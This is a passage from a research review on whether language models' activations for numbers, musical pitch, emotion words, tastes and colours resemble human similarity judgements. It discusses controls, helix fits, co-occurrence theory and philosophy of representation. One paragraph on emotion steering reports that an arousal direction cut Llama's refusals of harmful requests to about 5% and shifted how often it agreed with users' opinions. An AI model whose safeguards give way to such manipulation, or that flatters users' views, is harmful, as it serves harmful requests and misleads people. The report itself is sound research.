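Models also respond to how a number is written. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* reports similarity ratings from six models for pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Logarithmic distance and edit distance both predicted the ratings. Edit distance is the number of characters one has to change, add or remove to turn one number into the other, so 100 and 200 have an edit distance of 1. Together, the two measures explained 73% of the variance on average, compared with 61% for logarithmic distance alone and 21% for edit distance alone.

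The edit distance alone explained 31% when the prompt marked the numbers as text and 16% when it marked them as integers. Linear probes also recovered both distances from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The words "musical tone" and "Hz" in a prompt could likewise change how a model treats the digits, so results for bare numbers may not hold for frequencies.

If spelling dominated the pitch maps, tones with the same first digit would probably cluster. The tones at 415.30, 440, 466.16 and 493.88 hertz would lie together, with a gap between them and the tone at 392.00, even though each of the five is one semitone from the next. Singh and Chopra report no clusters, so if the model is sorting numbers, size probably matters more than spelling. It would be useful to check the top of the scale, where C6, at 1,046.50 hertz, is the only tone with four digits before the decimal point. A tokenizer that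 groups digits in threes from the left would start it with "104", which looks like a smaller number than any of the others. An unusually large gap between C6 and the B just below it would suggest that spelling affects the map.

The layer profiles do not settle the question either. Cacioli found the logarithmic order clearest in the later half of the network, where the pitch arc deforms. This could mean that the arc is more than a number line, but the difference could also come from the choice of token. Cacioli took activations from the number itself, while Singh and Chopra took them from the "Hz" after it, where information about the number's size may persist only through the layers in which it helps to predict what follows.

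Cacioli also tested whether the model uses the order. He shifted Llama's activations along a direction that tracks number size while the model compared two quantities. At layer 5, this changed the answer probabilities about four times as much as shifts in random directions did. At layer 23, where the order was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. The effect at layer 5 was small, about 3 percentage points, and 26 numbers are too few to identify a single direction among 4,096 dimensions. Even so, the layer where the order is clearest may not be the one the model uses to compare sizes.

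### Three controls

The simplest control is to give the model the same numbers without a sound context. Like the tone prompts, a sentence such as "The price of the item is 261.63 dollars" ends in the same word for every item. The researcher would score each layer against the human pitch ratings, as for the tones. If prices formed an equally good arc, the pitch result would show only that the model sorts numbers. A clearly better match for the tones would mean that the sound context contributes to the result.

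A second control replaces hertz with note names such as C4 and B4. This removes the frequencies but introduces a new shortcut, because C4 and C5 share a letter, while C4 and B4 share a digit. As with colour names that share a word, averaging the tokens' vectors would make tones an octave apart look alike. Two checks avoid this problem. The first compares C sharp and D flat, which are different names for the same piano key, so a model that represents pitch should place them together. The second mixes the formats and tests whether "261.63 Hz" is closer to C5 than to B4, since neither note name shares any spelling with the frequency.

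Cacioli found that activations were less similar for the same amount in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", than for different amounts in the same unit. Hertz and note names in the mixed test would probably form two separate groups for the same reason. Subtracting each group's average vector before measuring the distances would remove most of the difference between the groups.

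The most informative control uses the octave pairs, written in hertz. Number size gives no reason to expect a dip at 12 semitones, and spelling gives very little, because most of the pairs, like 261.63 and 523.25, have no digit in common in the same position. If the dip appeared when the numbers were presented as tones but not when they were presented as prices, neither number size nor spelling could explain it. The dip could still arise because the model decodes both frequencies as "C". That would be knowledge about music, but it might be knowledge of what notes are called rather than how they sound.

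### Helices in models trained on sound

Models trained on audio show what a positive result might look like. *Learning the helix topology of musical pitch* (2019) asked in its introduction whether a machine-learning algorithm could discover octave equivalence from recordings, without engineers building it in. *Helicality* (Sridhar and Lostanlen, 2020) then proposed a measure of how closely a set of points in three dimensions resembles a helix.

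Yagi and colleagues applied a version of this measure to two music generators, Jukebox and MusicGen. They used 36 notes, covering three octaves, from each of 92 synthesised instruments. At every layer, they found the five main directions of variation and fitted a helix to the notes in each combination of three directions. The score is 1 divided by the mean squared distance between the notes and the fitted helix. Scores at each instrument's best layer averaged 2.28 for Jukebox and 1.16 for MusicGen, compared with 0.37 for random points.

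Scoring higher than random points is weak evidence of a helix, because notes that were in order but formed no circle would do so too. Perfect order along one of the three coordinates, with noise in the other two, would score a little over .5 if each coordinate has a variance of 1, which would fit the score for random points. In Jukebox, even the lowest-scoring instrument, the ocarina, reached .81, and the Hammond organ reached 9.41. But a high score does not always mean one turn per octave. The fit allowed anything from 4 to 12 semitones per turn, and an electric guitar produced two turns per octave, which puts F sharp at the same position on the circle as C.

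Some of the helix may come directly from the sound. Yagi and colleagues also made artificial tones and varied which frequencies sounded alongside the main one. The best score in Jukebox, 7.74, came from a tone with components at ½, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the main frequency. Moving this tone up an octave doubles the frequency of each component, so four of the five coincide with components of the original. Pure tones, which have no such overlap, scored only 0.62. Yagi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the helix originates in the Transformer or in the representation it receives.

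The octave spike in the human ratings may partly reflect a physical overlap between the sounds, because five of the ten harmonic components in the C4 that listeners heard coincide with components of C5. A language model given the text "261.63 Hz" has no access to that overlap and would have to learn the octave relation from what people write.

Exposure to music does not always produce octave equivalence. Grasse and Tata (2026), in *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music*, compared several audio networks with two ideal tables, one based only on pitch height and the other only on note names regardless of octave. All the networks represented pitch height, but none of the pretrained ones showed octave equivalence, not even MERT, which was trained on music.

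They then trained two speech networks, Wav2Vec 2.0 and Data2Vec, on a further 460 hours of speech and 460 hours of music, without labels. Octave equivalence still did not appear until they trained the networks to transcribe the notes in piano recordings. Training on speech recognition did not have this effect, so the effect seems to come from the musical task rather than from labelled training in general.

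This result is compatible with the one for Jukebox and MusicGen. The networks were trained differently, and Grasse and Tata compared distances between whole vectors, while Yagi and colleagues searched for the three directions that best fitted a helix. That search could find a small helix that comparing whole vectors would miss.

The same could be true of language models, since an arc in the distances between whole vectors does not exclude a 12-semitone circle in a few minor directions. Writing about music might teach the octave more directly than recordings do, because notes an octave apart share a name. Fitting a helix to the activations for the 25 tones, and to those for the same numbers presented as prices, would show whether such a circle exists and whether it depends on the sound context.

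## Do emotion and taste follow the same course through the layers?

Unlike the colour and pitch prompts, the emotion and taste prompts end with an ordinary name, such as "afraid" or "quinine". The last token's vector therefore contains information about the item from layer 0, and the model has no digits to decode. If input format alone shaped the layer profile, both domains should match the human data early. In Singh and Chopra's results, taste matches early, but the match for emotion peaks last of the four domains and then stays fairly stable.

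### Emotion words

Singh and Chopra completed the sentence "Describe the person who is feeling" with an emotion word. At the peak layer, the words form a map of valence and arousal, and its match to the human structure is "comparatively stable across later layers". This contradicts the paper's claim that the structure weakens in the late layers in every domain. As with colour, Singh and Chopra don't report the scores or the number of items, and they give bootstrap intervals only for Gemma-7B, so it is unclear how much the match falls.

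The human data come from ratings of words, so a model can match them by representing only what the words connote. A stable profile means that the late layers still separate words with different connotations. It gives little evidence about whether structure based on sensation would also last.

Singh and Chopra's use of cosine dissimilarity adds a further problem, because it can treat opposite emotions as identical. ANEW rates valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 9. Suppose one word is rated (2, 2, 2), meaning unpleasant, calm and powerless, and another is rated the opposite, (8, 8, 8). Their cosine dissimilarity is 0, because the ratings are proportional. Subtracting the midpoint, 5, would change the ratings to (−3, −3, −3) and (3, 3, 3) and raise the dissimilarity to 2, the highest possible value. Singh and Chopra do not mention doing this. Even if they did, a mild and an intense emotion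 in the same direction from the midpoint would count as identical. The ordinary distance between the ratings would avoid both problems.

### Emotions in Reddit comments

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used whole texts instead of single words. They gave models Reddit comments that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral, and asked the models for the emotion. They averaged the activations over all tokens and kept only the comments that the model classified correctly, which were about 19% of comments for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Mistral-7B.

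For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier on the activations to tell the two apart, and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between them. They then made a two-dimensional MDS map for each layer, fitted it to the ANEW ratings of valence and arousal, and compared the fit with those from 2,000 shuffles of the emotion names. At most 17 emotions had ANEW ratings.

| Model | Layers | Layers with a significant match | Expected by chance |
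|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 36 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 17 | 2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 34 | 4 |

The match is significant in all of the last 14 layers of Mistral and in mostly late layers of Llama. This is consistent with Singh and Chopra's claim that the emotion map does not disappear before the output. It does not show that the match is stable, because the match could weaken considerably from one layer to another and still be significant in both. The classifiers' average accuracy also dropped slightly in the final layers.

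The weak alignment in Mistral's early layers may be a product of the method. Choi and Weber's classifiers penalise large weights, so they work less well when activations are small, as they usually are in early layers. When Choi and Weber instead used the cosine distance between the average vectors for the emotions, which ignores size, they found broad, significant alignment across all layers, so some emotion structure may exist from the start.

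In the maps, the emotions form a V, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. The human ratings have a similar shape, because very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to be arousing. Choi and Weber interpret the V as a sign that the model's emotion space is slightly curved, like the human one.

The horseshoe effect could also produce this shape, because accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the distances between very different emotions level off. Neutral would lie at the bend, and the second axis would represent how extreme an emotion is, which correlates with arousal. A model that represented only valence could then fit both axes of the human map. A better test of arousal would compare emotions that are about equally unpleasant but differ in arousal, such as anger and sadness.

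### Separate directions for valence and arousal

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, searched for a separate arousal direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They used the same collection of comments but read the last token. For each emotion e, they calculated

vector for e = average over comments labelled e − average over neutral comments.

They asked each model to rate the valence and arousal of the 27 emotion names. At every layer, they then fitted one direction to predict the valence ratings from the emotion vectors and another to predict the arousal ratings. The best correlations were .96 to .97 for valence and .79 to .87 for arousal. These are probably too high, because they were measured on the same 27 emotions used for the fit.

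A harder test used human ratings of 44,728 English words. In Llama, the words' positions along the valence direction correlated most strongly with the valence ratings at layer 6, at .71. For arousal, the highest correlation was .23, at layer 7. The valence direction accounts for about half of the variation in people's valence ratings, and the arousal direction accounts for about 5% of the variation in their arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues argue that arousal depends on context, which single words lack.

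They also report that the emotions form a circle, as in Russell's model. They measure circularity by dividing the points' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. The result was 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.83, so only Llama's value is clearly higher. The choice of emotions also leaves part of the circle empty. Llama rated only sadness and disappointment as lower in arousal than neutral, so the list contains no emotion that is both pleasant and calm.

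The best evidence that arousal is a major dimension comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Choi and Weber, the first principal component of the model's emotion vectors correlated with valence at .81 and the second with arousal at .66.

Sun and colleagues show the circle at layer 31 of Llama's 32 and report a similar arrangement in other layers. This is consistent with Singh and Chopra's stable profile, but Sun and colleagues use fitted directions instead of distances between whole vectors. They also average over many comments, which removes much of the variation unrelated to emotion. Choi and Weber's cosine check is closer to Singh and Chopra's method, though it also uses averages. The three studies have no model in common.

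### Steering along the emotion directions

Both groups added these directions to a model's activations, a method called steering, to test whether they affect what the model writes. Choi and Weber steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct at three layers with the direction that separated joy from anger while the model responded to "Write one sentence." Three people rated 80 sentences for emotional tone from 1 (negative) to 10 (positive). Sentences steered towards joy averaged 7.29, and those steered towards anger averaged 1.08.

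Sentences steered towards anger also averaged 2.43 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 8.45 for joy, and expletives made up about 40% of their recognisable words. Choi and Weber report no unsteered sentences for comparison, so it is unclear how much each steering direction contributed to the difference.

Sun and colleagues steered at every layer and used a program to rate the tone of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. In Llama, steering with the valence direction raised valence (pleasantness) by .75 or lowered it by .73. Steering with the arousal direction raised arousal by .50 but lowered it by only .16. Steering towards higher valence also raised arousal by .49, nearly as much as the arousal direction did, so the effects of the two directions are only partly separate.

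The arousal direction also changed behaviour with no obvious connection to emotion. Llama normally refused 86.5% of the harmful requests in a test set. It refused 59.5% with moderate steering towards high arousal and 93.5% with the same amount towards low arousal. Random directions had almost no effect. The strongest steering reduced refusals to about 5%, but arousal steering at that strength produced abnormal text in 29% to 71% of answers. In one test of political opinions, Llama agreed with the user's stated view 78% of the time without steering, 61% with low-arousal steering and 84% with high-arousal steering.

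Sun and colleagues suggest that these changes come from individual words. Llama's refusals usually begin with "I can't", and the output vectors for such words lie towards low arousal and unpleasantness, so steering makes those words more or less likely. The directions therefore influence behaviour, but the model need not base its decision to refuse on an emotional state. The experiment also doesn't show which layers matter, because the researchers steered all of them together.

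*Do LLMs "Feel"?* gives further evidence that emotion directions affect the output. The researchers induced six basic emotions with over 99% accuracy by adjusting components across the layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. None of these experiments tests whether the distances between emotions matter, since a direction can affect the output even if the map as a whole fits human ratings poorly.

### Ten tastes, four ending in "sugar"

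For taste, Singh and Chopra used the prompt "The description of taste on tongue given by", followed by one of the ten names. They report that the match with people appears in early layers and degrades quickly. The Procrustes score is high at the peak, but the RSA score is lower than in the other domains and the profile is noisier.

Sugar and its mixtures with salt, acid and quinine all have names that end in "sugar", so at layer 0 the three mixtures should have the same or nearly the same last-token vector, and plain sugar probably has a similar one. This grouping partly fits the human data. The highest sample value that Marjieh and colleagues print, .25, is for acid–sugar compared with quinine–sugar, not for acid or quinine compared with plain sugar.

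The spelling of the names thus groups some sweet items before the model processes them. Attention then adds information from the words "salt", "acid" and "quinine", which would make these items less similar. This could produce an early peak and a rapid decline without any representation of taste. Researchers could check this by reversing the names, as in "sugar-quinine", or by leaving out the six pairs of items that both end in "sugar".

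The high Procrustes score is weak evidence, because unrelated maps of ten points average about .40 and choosing the best layer also raises the score. The human map is also partly arbitrary. All pairs of tastes that people never confused have the same dissimilarity, 1, but at most three points can be equally far apart on a flat map. If four or more tastes were never confused with one another, MDS has to distort some of the distances between them.

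RSA avoids this distortion, so its low score deserves more weight, but ties in the human data limit it too. Suppose that 30 of the 45 pairs were tied at 1. A model that ordered everything else correctly, but gave those 30 pairs slightly different values, would score

√[1 − (30³ − 30) / (45³ − 45)] = .84.

Errors in the human data would lower the attainable score further, by an unknown amount. The bootstrap can't settle this, because drawing ten tastes with replacement gives only six or seven different ones on average. Taste may well have some structure in the early layers, but the results don't show that it resembles the structure of human taste.

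### Does taste come first and emotion last?

Singh and Chopra's overview figure shows taste peaking first, followed by pitch, colour and emotion. They attribute this order to complexity, with simpler structures peaking earlier, but they don't define simplicity. If simpler meant having fewer dimensions, pitch would come first, because tones can lie along a line, whereas four equally dissimilar tastes would need three dimensions.

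Differences between the prompts explain the first three places at least as well. The name of a taste is available immediately at the last token, whereas the model has to move information about a frequency from the digits to "Hz" and has to decode a hex code. Emotion does not fit this explanation, because its names are also available immediately.

The late peak may occur because the model needs many layers to separate emotion words that appear in similar sentences, such as "happy" and "sad". Sun and colleagues' test on single words counts against this, since valence matched human ratings best at layer 6. The late peak may instead result from the flat profile. If the score barely changes over 15 layers, a little noise can determine which layer scores highest, so the peak's position means little. The first layer at which the score reaches, say, 90% of its maximum would be a more useful measure.

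The number of items does not explain the order directly. The human data contain 10 tastes, 25 tones and 14 colours, so the counts neither rise nor fall steadily from taste to colour. But small sets make the peak layer less certain, especially for taste.

The choice of model could matter more. Singh and Chopra's main maps show the clearest example in each domain: Gemma-7B (28 layers) for taste and emotion, Qwen-3-4B (36 layers) for pitch and Llama-3-8B (32 layers) for colour. Layer 14 is therefore halfway through Gemma but only 39% of the way through Qwen. A fair comparison would use relative depth and check the order separately in each of the four models. Singh and Chopra already have all the profiles needed to do this.

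Even if all four models agreed, the prompts could still be the cause, because every model received the same ones. Researchers could test this by using names in every domain, such as "red" and "C4", and ending every prompt with the same word after the name. If the order reflects the complexity of the structures, it should stay the same. If the prompts caused it, colour and pitch should peak earlier, at about the same depth as taste.

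## Why would text alone produce such geometry, and does that make it perceptual?

A model can learn which colours are alike without seeing them if people write about similar colours in similar contexts. "Red" and "orange" both appear near "fire" and "sunset", and "blue" and "green" both appear near "sea". If the overlap between the contexts of two hue words depends only on how far apart the hues are on the colour wheel, simple algebra turns these overlaps into a circle of vectors. This does not settle whether a circle derived from word use represents how colours look.

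### From shared contexts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words occur close together. If words i and j were unrelated, they would meet with probability P(i)P(j). The excess over that is

M(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)],

where P(i,j) is the probability with which they actually meet. M is 0 for unrelated words, .67 for words that meet twice as often as chance, and −2 for words that never meet. Methods such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word, approximately choose vectors whose dot products reproduce this table. Any regular pattern in the table therefore becomes a shape in the vectors.

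Take four hues in ring order, and suppose that M is 1 for a hue with itself, .5 for neighbours and 0 for opposites:

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | .5 | 0 | .5 |
| Yellow | .5 | 1 | .5 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | .5 | 1 | .5 |
| Blue | .5 | 0 | .5 | 1 |

The table is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. To find the shape, we look for the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns of four values that multiplication by the table only scales, by a factor called the eigenvalue.

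| Pattern (red, yellow, green, blue) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The pattern of ones gives every hue the same value, so centring the vectors removes it. The pattern with eigenvalue 0 contributes nothing. The two remaining patterns are a cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) and a sine (0, 1, 0, −1). Scaling each to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue puts red at (.71, 0), yellow at (0, .71), green at (−.71, 0) and blue at (0, −.71). The hues lie on a circle, with neighbours 1 apart and opposites 1.41 apart.

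The two eigenvalues are equal because the sine is the cosine shifted by one hue, and the table treats all hues alike. Real text may not treat them alike. For example, if writers often mentioned red and green together because of traffic lights, M for that pair might rise to .4. The eigenvalue of the cosine would then drop to .6, and red and green would move in to .55 from the centre while yellow and blue stayed at .71. The circle would become an oval with the hues in the same order.

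### Months, years and the missing test on colour

Karkada and colleagues prove the general case, for any number of evenly spaced items on a ring. With more than four items, the cosine and sine that go round once are joined by faster ones that go round twice, three times and so on. When M falls off exponentially with separation, the amplitude of the nth pair is proportional to

aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)],

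where σ measures how far the association between words reaches, on a scale that gives the whole ring a length of 2. For σ = 1, the second pair is about half as large as the first. The circle then accounts for only 59% of the spread of the vectors, and the rest bends the ring out of its plane, into a saddle when one plots it in three dimensions. This does not upset the order of the distances, because all the pairs together still reproduce M, which falls steadily with separation. A layer with this geometry would get a perfect rank correlation with distance around the ring even though two fifths of the spread lay outside the circle.

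Their tests use months, the years 1700 to 2020 and the US states. They trained word vectors on Wikipedia and also recorded activations from Gemma-2-2B, one of the models in the colour study by Loyola and colleagues. In both the vectors and the activations, the months formed a ring and the years formed an open, rippled curve, much as the formulas predict. "May" was out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, and the two world wars put kinks in the curve of the years.

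The ring of months also survived when Karkada and colleagues removed all information about which months occur together. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs with December and "beach" with August, so months that share these words stay close to each other. A small set of seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. If colour works the same way, words such as "sunset", "grass" and "rust" would produce the ring without sentences that mention two colours, and the traffic lights would matter less than the calculation above suggests.

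None of this work tests colour, though Karkada and colleagues mention the colour wheel as a case their theory should cover. The word counts that Abdou and colleagues used as a baseline weakly matched CIELAB, which is encouraging but doesn't test for symmetry. A direct check would be easy. It would count how often each pair of hue words occurs together in a large body of text, average the values of M at each separation on the ring, and measure how much of the variation in M those averages explain. For months, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, found that such averages explain 87% of the variation. Colour words will probably do worse, because they are unevenly spaced, their frequencies differ widely, and some are ambiguous, such as "orange", which also names a fruit.

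### The shape follows the text

Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other symmetries, and their musical example shows how geometry from co-occurrence can differ from perceptual geometry. They counted how often the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving all the chords up or down by the same number of semitones hardly changes the counts. This symmetry again leads to circles. Because composers tend to follow a chord with one a fifth (seven semitones) away, C major lies between F major and G major in the main circle, while C sharp major, only one semitone up, is 150 degrees away.

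People who rate the similarity of single tones put C next to C sharp. The circle in the chord vectors doesn't conflict with this, since chords aren't single tones, but it shows that such a circle can be real, regular and musically meaningful without resembling the ratings. A model that had learned note names mainly from chord sequences might well arrange them by fifths. This is one more reason to repeat the pitch experiment with note names, because if the model arranged them in order of pitch, co-occurrence in chord sequences could not be the source of that order.

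The paper's third example is the finding by other researchers that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations roughly as they lie on the celestial sphere. Storan and colleagues looked for the source of this arrangement in 24 astronomy books. Only four, all observing guides, mention objects together according to how close they are in the sky. In a sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large as the four guides combined, the correlation between co-occurrence and position was .01. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the theory because the researchers chose the guides by this same correlation. Still, it suggests that a small amount of the right text can matter more than a large amount of general text. For colour, the right text might be paint catalogues, fashion writing or the source code of web pages.

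### Distance along the curve

So far the theory concerns fixed word vectors. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask a more general question: if a model represents hue as a closed curve, what do distances between its vectors mean? They assume that for two similar hues, a small distance d apart on the hue circle, the cosine similarity of the vectors u and v falls off as

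cos(u,v) ≈ 1 − c·d²

for some constant c. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is always 2 − 2cos(u,v), which here is about 2c·d². The distance between the two vectors is therefore about √(2c) times d. Any route around the hue circle consists of many such small steps, so the length of the matching route along the curve is √(2c) times as long. Distances along the curve reproduce the hue circle exactly, up to a choice of unit, however much the curve bends on its way.

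The assumption covers only neighbouring hues. The straight-line distance between opposite hues could be shorter or longer than the circle suggests, depending on how the curve bends. In the layer studies, a layer could therefore follow the hue circle faithfully and still get a mediocre RSA score, because a rank correlation counts all pairs equally and only 14 of the 91 pairs in a closed ring of 14 colours are neighbours. Singh and Chopra's Isomap maps, which follow chains of neighbours, are closer to what the theorem describes.

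Modell and colleagues tested this on three sets of vectors. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the years of the twentieth century lay along the curve in nearly perfect order, but recent years were farther apart than early ones. The distances fitted well (a correlation of .99) only after the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019. In an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, dates of the year fitted a plain circle with a correlation of .97. Colours in the same model formed a loop in the right order, but the researchers call the match in distances only "weakly plausible".

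They got even that result only after dropping pale and very bright colours, names that did not obviously refer to a colour, and some outliers, and keeping only the first few principal components of the vectors. They doubt that the discarded components were noise, since these often showed clear structure. They also suggest that the model uses a cycle of hues rather than red-green-blue values, but among vivid colours the red-green-blue values form a cycle too. Their reference for comparison is the angle of hue, which comes from a formula rather than from people's judgements of similarity.

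### Nothing here picks out a layer

Taken literally, the co-occurrence theory describes layer 0, where each token still has one fixed vector. This fits the finding that plain colour names match CIELAB best at or near layer 0 in most models. The theory doesn't explain why the match would weaken or improve in later layers. In Karkada and colleagues' data, whether the ring of months improved with depth depended on the prompt. When Gemma received only the word "May", the month stayed out of place in every layer. In the sentence "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its place on the ring through the layers, because the earlier words made clear that "May" meant the month.

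Researchers who apply the theory to activations choose the layer empirically. Storan and colleagues used layer 72 of Mistral Large 2 for the stars because the positions were easiest to decode there, and layer 3 of a small chord model because the expected pattern was strong there. They state that their theorems are about word embeddings and that applying them to activations rests on an empirical premise.

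Hex codes and frequencies fit the theory worst. The theory needs a vector for each item, but a hex code is several tokens, none of which is a colour. Karkada and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with years, which Gemma splits into single digits. Years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar activations. For US states, the main direction of variation separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the others, and the researchers left that direction out of their figure. The theory therefore can't explain the ring that Singh and Chopra found for hex codes without a further step, in which the model connects each code with a colour whose word statistics it has learned.

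### Do different languages give the same geometry?

If word use shapes the ring, a model's activations could show whether speakers of different languages use colour words alike. For each pair of languages, Loyola and colleagues took colours with names in both, built a similarity table for each language from the model's activations, and compared the two tables with CKA. They then averaged the results over the pairs.

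| Model | Layer 0 | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | .60 | .44 | .30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .62 | .13 | .47 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | .56 | .54 | .34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .71 | .57 | .56 |
| Mistral-7B | .66 | .50 | .48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .62 | .28 | .29 |

Agreement ranges from .56 to .71 at the embeddings and from .29 to .56 at the final layer. In Gemma-2-9B it falls almost to zero halfway through the layers and then recovers, so not every model drifts steadily towards language-specific structure. These values are well above the scores of about .2 against CIELAB, so Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn "universal color-language geometry, not universal color-perception geometry".

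The first half of that conclusion needs some care, since two languages can agree just because their colour names repeat words in the same pattern. In English, "dark green" resembles "dark blue" because both contain "dark", and in Spanish "verde oscuro" resembles "azul oscuro" because both contain "oscuro". Even if the word vectors held no information about colour, the two languages' tables of similarities for dark and light green and blue could be identical, with a CKA of 1. Loyola and colleagues note that borrowed words and shared fragments of words raise the agreement further. Single-word names in languages with different scripts, such as Korean and Russian, would be a stricter test.

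Part of the gap between the two scores, .6 and .2, could also come from the measure itself, because the scores have different chance levels. With 150 colours and activations that vary evenly along 100 dimensions, the approximation for linear CKA from the study of shuffled brain data gives a chance score of about .40 between two languages. For the same activations against CIELAB, which has three dimensions, it gives about .09. These values are only illustrative, but some of the matched sets must be small, because Portuguese contributes just 164 names. Shuffling the colours within one language would show how much of the gap comes from the measure.

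The match is weak, but names with a basic colour term reached about .4 against CIELAB in some models, and CIELAB is itself an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Loyola and colleagues attribute the match to contexts such as "sky blue" and "blood red", which is the co-occurrence account. On that account, both language and perception can contribute to the geometry. People with similar eyes look at similar skies and write about them in many languages, so their texts agree partly because they see similar things. We would therefore expect languages to agree if the geometry came from perception indirectly, through text.

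One could test the two readings by averaging the similarity tables of all the languages, which would dilute the habits of any single one, and comparing the average with human judgements. The average should fit better than a typical single language does if the part the languages share comes from perception, but hardly better if it comes from how people build colour phrases. Until someone does this, it is fair to say that the models have "a geometry of colour language", but the scores are not enough to justify adding "not of colour perception".

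### When does a match count as a representation?

Even a perfect match would not settle whether the model represents colours. Philosophers use the term structural correspondence for a pairing of internal states with outside things that preserves the relations among those things, as the points on a map preserve the relations among streets. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses the match between BERT and CIELAB as one of his main examples and argues that the match alone shows very little. With enough freedom in choosing the pairing, almost any structure corresponds to almost any other, so if correspondence were sufficient for representation, representations would be everywhere.

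Most defenders of the idea therefore add that the system has to use the correspondence, and that this use has to explain why it succeeds at some task. The usual example is the rat's hippocampus, where cells that respond to neighbouring places are strongly connected. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain finds a short path by following these connections, which works because they mirror the layout of the place.

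Williams argues that language models pose a particular difficulty because their inputs, outputs and training data are text, so their tasks seem to be tasks with text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the point in 2020 with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable. It learns to continue English messages convincingly but has no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. Some philosophers reply that structure supplies the connection. Williams answers that a model's internal structure may correspond to colours only because it corresponds to the use of colour words, which corresponds to colours, and that word use may provide the whole explanation. The co-occurrence account describes this kind of indirect link. Williams still thinks it is a real possibility that text-only models represent the real world, provided that the correspondence between their internal structure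 and the world plays the right role.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives checkable conditions for representation. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. He leaves open whether the features are in the text or in the world.

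Information here has its technical meaning, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Four equally likely hues have 2 bits of uncertainty. If a layer shows only whether a colour is warm or cool, with two hues in each group, 1 bit remains, so the layer carries 1 bit of information about the hue. The layer studies of colour meet this first condition, since their scores are better than shuffled ones. A match is not enough to establish the other conditions, which require changing the state and observing the behaviour. For example, a researcher could rotate the activation for "red" by 30 degrees within the plane of the ring and check whether the model now describes the colour as orange, and whether further rotation leads through yellow and green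 in order. The steering experiments on emotion and the shifted numbers in Cacioli's study are steps in this direction for other domains.

Yetman requires robust behaviour, while the defenders of exploitation require success, and this difference could matter here. A person who always holds the map upside down reliably gets lost, but Yetman would say they still have a map. By the same reasoning, a model that consistently named the opposite hue would represent colours but use the representation wrongly, a conclusion that is hard to reach on a theory that requires success.

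### Which point is red?

Even if the turned activation did lead through the hues in order, a sceptic could still ask what makes one point on the ring stand for red rather than green. In the four-hue example, structure alone doesn't determine which point corresponds to which colour in the world, because the ring fits onto itself in eight ways (four turns and their mirror images), all of which preserve every distance.

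Human colour similarities are uneven, and this unevenness is enough to match most colours between two tables of ratings. In the matching test by Kawakita and colleagues, a computer used only the dissimilarities to pair 91% of GPT-4's colours with the correct human ones. But the matching doesn't establish which row of the human table corresponds to red light, which people know from seeing the colours.

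Matching a model's ring of colours to actual hues takes very little outside information. If the ring is even, labelling two hues that are not opposites determines all the others. Text offers many candidates for such labels, though most of them, like "blood is red", only connect words to other words. Hex codes are unusual because a screen turns the text #FF0000 into red light without anyone interpreting it, so a model that writes the correct code for "red" is doing something that succeeds or fails outside language. For colour at least, this weakens the claim that a model trained on text can only perform tasks with text, but taste has no equivalent of the hex code.

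People blind from birth are a helpful comparison, because they too have to learn about colour from what others say. They can know that orange lies between red and yellow, and can mean the same by "red" as everyone else, so knowing how colours are related evidently doesn't require seeing them. But they also handle tomatoes and bricks and talk with people who can see them, which gives their words a connection to things that a model trained on text lacks. Knowing the colour ring doesn't imply knowing what red looks like, either for a blind person or for a language model. "Perceptual" is a reasonable word for the model's geometry if it means that the distances resemble those in human judgements, but it is misleading if it suggests that anything in the model resembles seeing.

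### Adding images

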